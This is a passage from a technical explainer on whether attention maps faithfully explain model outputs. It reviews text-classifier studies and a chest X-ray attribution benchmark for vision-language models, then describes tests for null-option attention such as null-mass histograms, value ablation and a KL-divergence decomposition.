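Jain and Wallace tested recurrent networks, which mix each word's vector with its neighbours' before the attention step. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance averaged only 0.37, compared with about 0.65 in a simpler model that didn't mix the words first. In one negative review, the model attended to the word "waste", but Jain and Wallace found other attention weights that emphasised "was" instead and left the prediction the same. Shuffling the weights at random changed the prediction by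 a median of only 0.006.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed inputs at the attention layer of text classifiers and checked whether the decision changed. In their main models, removing the input with the highest attention weight left the decision unchanged in at least 84% of cases on all four datasets. When they removed inputs one after another until the decision changed, ranking the inputs by gradient often took fewer removals than ranking them by attention weight. Attention did about as well as gradients only in models that did not combine information across words before the attention layer.

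Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights one text at a time, after training, so no single model had to produce them all. They trained a second model to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. It succeeded, but its maps differed less from the original's than Jain and Wallace's had. They then used each model's weights to guide a simple network that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, the network's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the second model's. The original weights evidently contained information about which words mattered.

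Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that some tasks barely need attention. On one set of news articles, making all the attention weights equal lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so a map from that task could explain very little. An attention map can be one of several explanations for an output, and they conclude that whether it counts as one depends on whether the reader wants a *plausible* explanation, which makes sense to a person, or a *faithful* one, which reflects how the model reached its output.

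These experiments used recurrent networks with one or two attention layers, but similar doubts apply to current language models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a model told not to use a particular word. When the model was otherwise very likely to use the word, the word's mention in the instruction received 0.011 of the attention in failures and 0.012 in successes, and "Do not" received 0.006 in both, so the attention weights could not show which instructions the model would follow.

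A null option answers only some of these objections:

| Objection | Does a null option answer it? |
|---|---|
| Weight must go somewhere even when nothing is relevant | Yes, if the model uses the option |
| The input with the highest weight may hardly affect the output | Partly, by taking over the weight that a no-op sink would hold |
| Very different weights can give the same prediction | No |
| Earlier layers have already mixed the inputs | No |
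| The task may not need attention at all | No |

The mixing problem is most serious in a transformer, where a patch's vector in a late layer may hold information from anywhere in the image. The radiologist's high ratings for the "No Attn" model are evidence that its maps were plausible, but showing that they are faithful requires changing the image and checking whether the output changes as the maps imply.

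### Testing maps against what the model used

*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* applies this kind of test to six chat models. Each question asks whether an X-ray shows a particular finding, and an expert has marked where the finding is. The researchers kept a question for a given model only if it passed three checks:

1. The model answers correctly.
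2. The answer changes when an image editor removes the finding from the marked region.
3. The answer stays the same when the editor alters the rest of the image.

The marked region is then necessary for the model's answer, so a faithful map should highlight it. Few cases passed. On one of the three datasets, Gemma3-4B answered 85% of the questions correctly, but only 3% of all its questions passed every check. This may be partly because the questions all concern findings that are present, so a model inclined to say yes will often be right without using the marked region. The low figure is also a reason for caution about the labelled cases used to set a threshold, because an expert's box shows where a map would be useful, not necessarily what the model relied on.

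The researchers tested 11 existing methods on the 1,880 cases where models answered directly. To turn a map into boxes, they rescaled it to the full range and kept the brightest 10% of its non-zero values, a rule that draws a box even when the map is nearly flat. They also tried tuning this cut-off for three of the methods. The table gives the overlap with the marked region, and the precision and recall after tuning:

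| Method | Overlap, fixed cut-off | Overlap, tuned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single attention head | 14.0% | 25.3% | 30.8% | 70.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 13.2% | 26.4% | 34.5% | 75.5% |
| Occlusion (covering small squares) | 20.4% | 25.8% | 37.6% | 67.1% |
| MedFocus | 37.9% | – | 45.4% | 77.7% |

Tuning helped mostly by making the boxes bigger. Another method, gradient-weighted attention, highlighted far too much and so covered almost all of every marked region, but its average overlap still works out at about 26%. Even after tuning, the best attention head therefore did no better than a method that hardly localizes. The six models use ordinary softmax, so these results don't show how a model with a trained null option would have done.

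*MedFocus* is the researchers' own method, and it doesn't use attention weights. It finds 11 anatomical regions, such as the left lung, and blacks out each one in turn, along with a few pairs. For each region c, it adds up how far the log-probability of every token in the model's original answer falls:

$$\Delta_c = \sum_t \max\big(0,\; \ln p_t^{\text{original}} - \ln p_t^{\text{region } c \text{ hidden}}\big)$$

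The method takes the region with the largest total as its explanation. Its lead over the next best method is widest on the dataset whose boxes mark the same anatomical regions, with 54% overlap compared with 39%. On a dataset with smaller marked areas, the overlaps are 15% and 14%.

MedFocus can also abstain. If exp(−Δ_c) is at least 0.75 for every region, it concludes that no single region drives the answer and returns the whole image. This threshold depends on the effect of the image, whereas a null-mass threshold depends on attention alone. MedFocus abstained much less often when models reasoned step by step, and the researchers suggest that reasoning makes models use the anatomy more. Another possible explanation is that Δ_c counts only decreases and adds them over all tokens, so a 100-token answer crosses the threshold if its log-probabilities fall by an average of just 0.003 per token.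 A threshold set on short answers may not suit long ones.

### Four failures and how to test for them

A null option can fail in ways that a good-looking map won't reveal:

| Failure | How it shows | Test | Result if the failure is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model ignores the option | A sink remains among the real inputs, or text with no match still gets a confident map | Histograms of null mass for matched and mismatched pairs | Both are close to 0 |
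| The option absorbs nearly everything | Maps are empty or very faint, even for obvious findings | The same histograms | Both are close to 1 |
| The option carries information | The map is clean but omits part of what the model used | Value norms, and ablating the option | The value vector is long, and zeroing it changes the output |
| The map looks better but doesn't follow the text | Different sentences highlight the same plausible area | Changing the text | The pattern within the image stays the same |

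**Null-mass histograms.** The developer plots null mass in one histogram for sentences paired with their own images and in another for the same sentences paired with the wrong images, as Zhang and colleagues did with mismatched translations. If the null option is useful, the mismatched pairs have clearly higher values. It isn't a problem if only the matched pairs cluster near zero, since every sentence may have something to match.

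The histograms should be separate for each head, because a dormant head with a null mass near 1 is normal. If every head has a null mass near 1, the developer can swap in a different image and see whether the output changes at all. It also helps to repeat the check during training. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, the newly added registers had barely changed early in the run, and the bright cells were still there.

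**Value norms and ablation.** After the value-norm check, a developer can ablate the null option in two ways. One sets the option's value to zero and leaves all the weights alone. The other removes the option from the softmax, so that its weight returns to the real inputs:

| Zero the value | Remove the option | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Output changes | The model uses the option to withhold attention |
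| Output changes | Output changes | The option also carries information |
| No change | No change | The model doesn't need the option on these inputs |

Removing a zero-value option divides the head's output by 1 − m, where m is the attention mass on that option. When m is 0.9, the output becomes ten times as large, so a large change doesn't mean the option held information. For a register, Fesser and colleagues swapped in the value from another image, which tests whether the information is specific to the image.

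GLoRIA's local matching score uses cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. The two ablations produce summary vectors that differ only in length, so they give the same score. If either ablation changes the score, the token's vector was affecting the match.

Removing a real input needs similar care. Serrano and Smith renormalised the remaining weights so that the output wouldn't shrink in a way that never occurred in training. But a model with a null option produces small outputs many times during training. For such a model, it is better to mask the input's score and let the softmax divide the freed weight among the remaining inputs and the null option. In the effusion sentence at the start of this section, masking region 1 raises the null mass from 0.10 to 0.22.

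**Changing the text.** When the text changes, the null mass can change, the pattern within the image can change, or both. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new weights separates exactly into these parts:

$$D(a \,\|\, a') = \underbrace{m\ln\frac{m}{m'} + (1-m)\ln\frac{1-m}{1-m'}}_{\text{change in null mass}} + \underbrace{(1-m)\,D(\tilde a \,\|\, \tilde a')}_{\text{change in pattern}}$$

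Here a and a′ include the null option, and ã and ã′ are the renormalised weights on the image. Going from the effusion sentence to the comparison sentence gives a total of 1.76, which comes entirely from the null mass. A developer who measured only the total might conclude that the map follows the text, even though the pattern over the image has not changed.

For swaps such as "left" and "right", the pattern is the part that should change, and it should move towards the correct side. The test also needs a control in which the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, such as replacing "is stable" with "has not changed". If the pattern shifts as much for the paraphrase as for the swap, the map is responding to wording rather than meaning.
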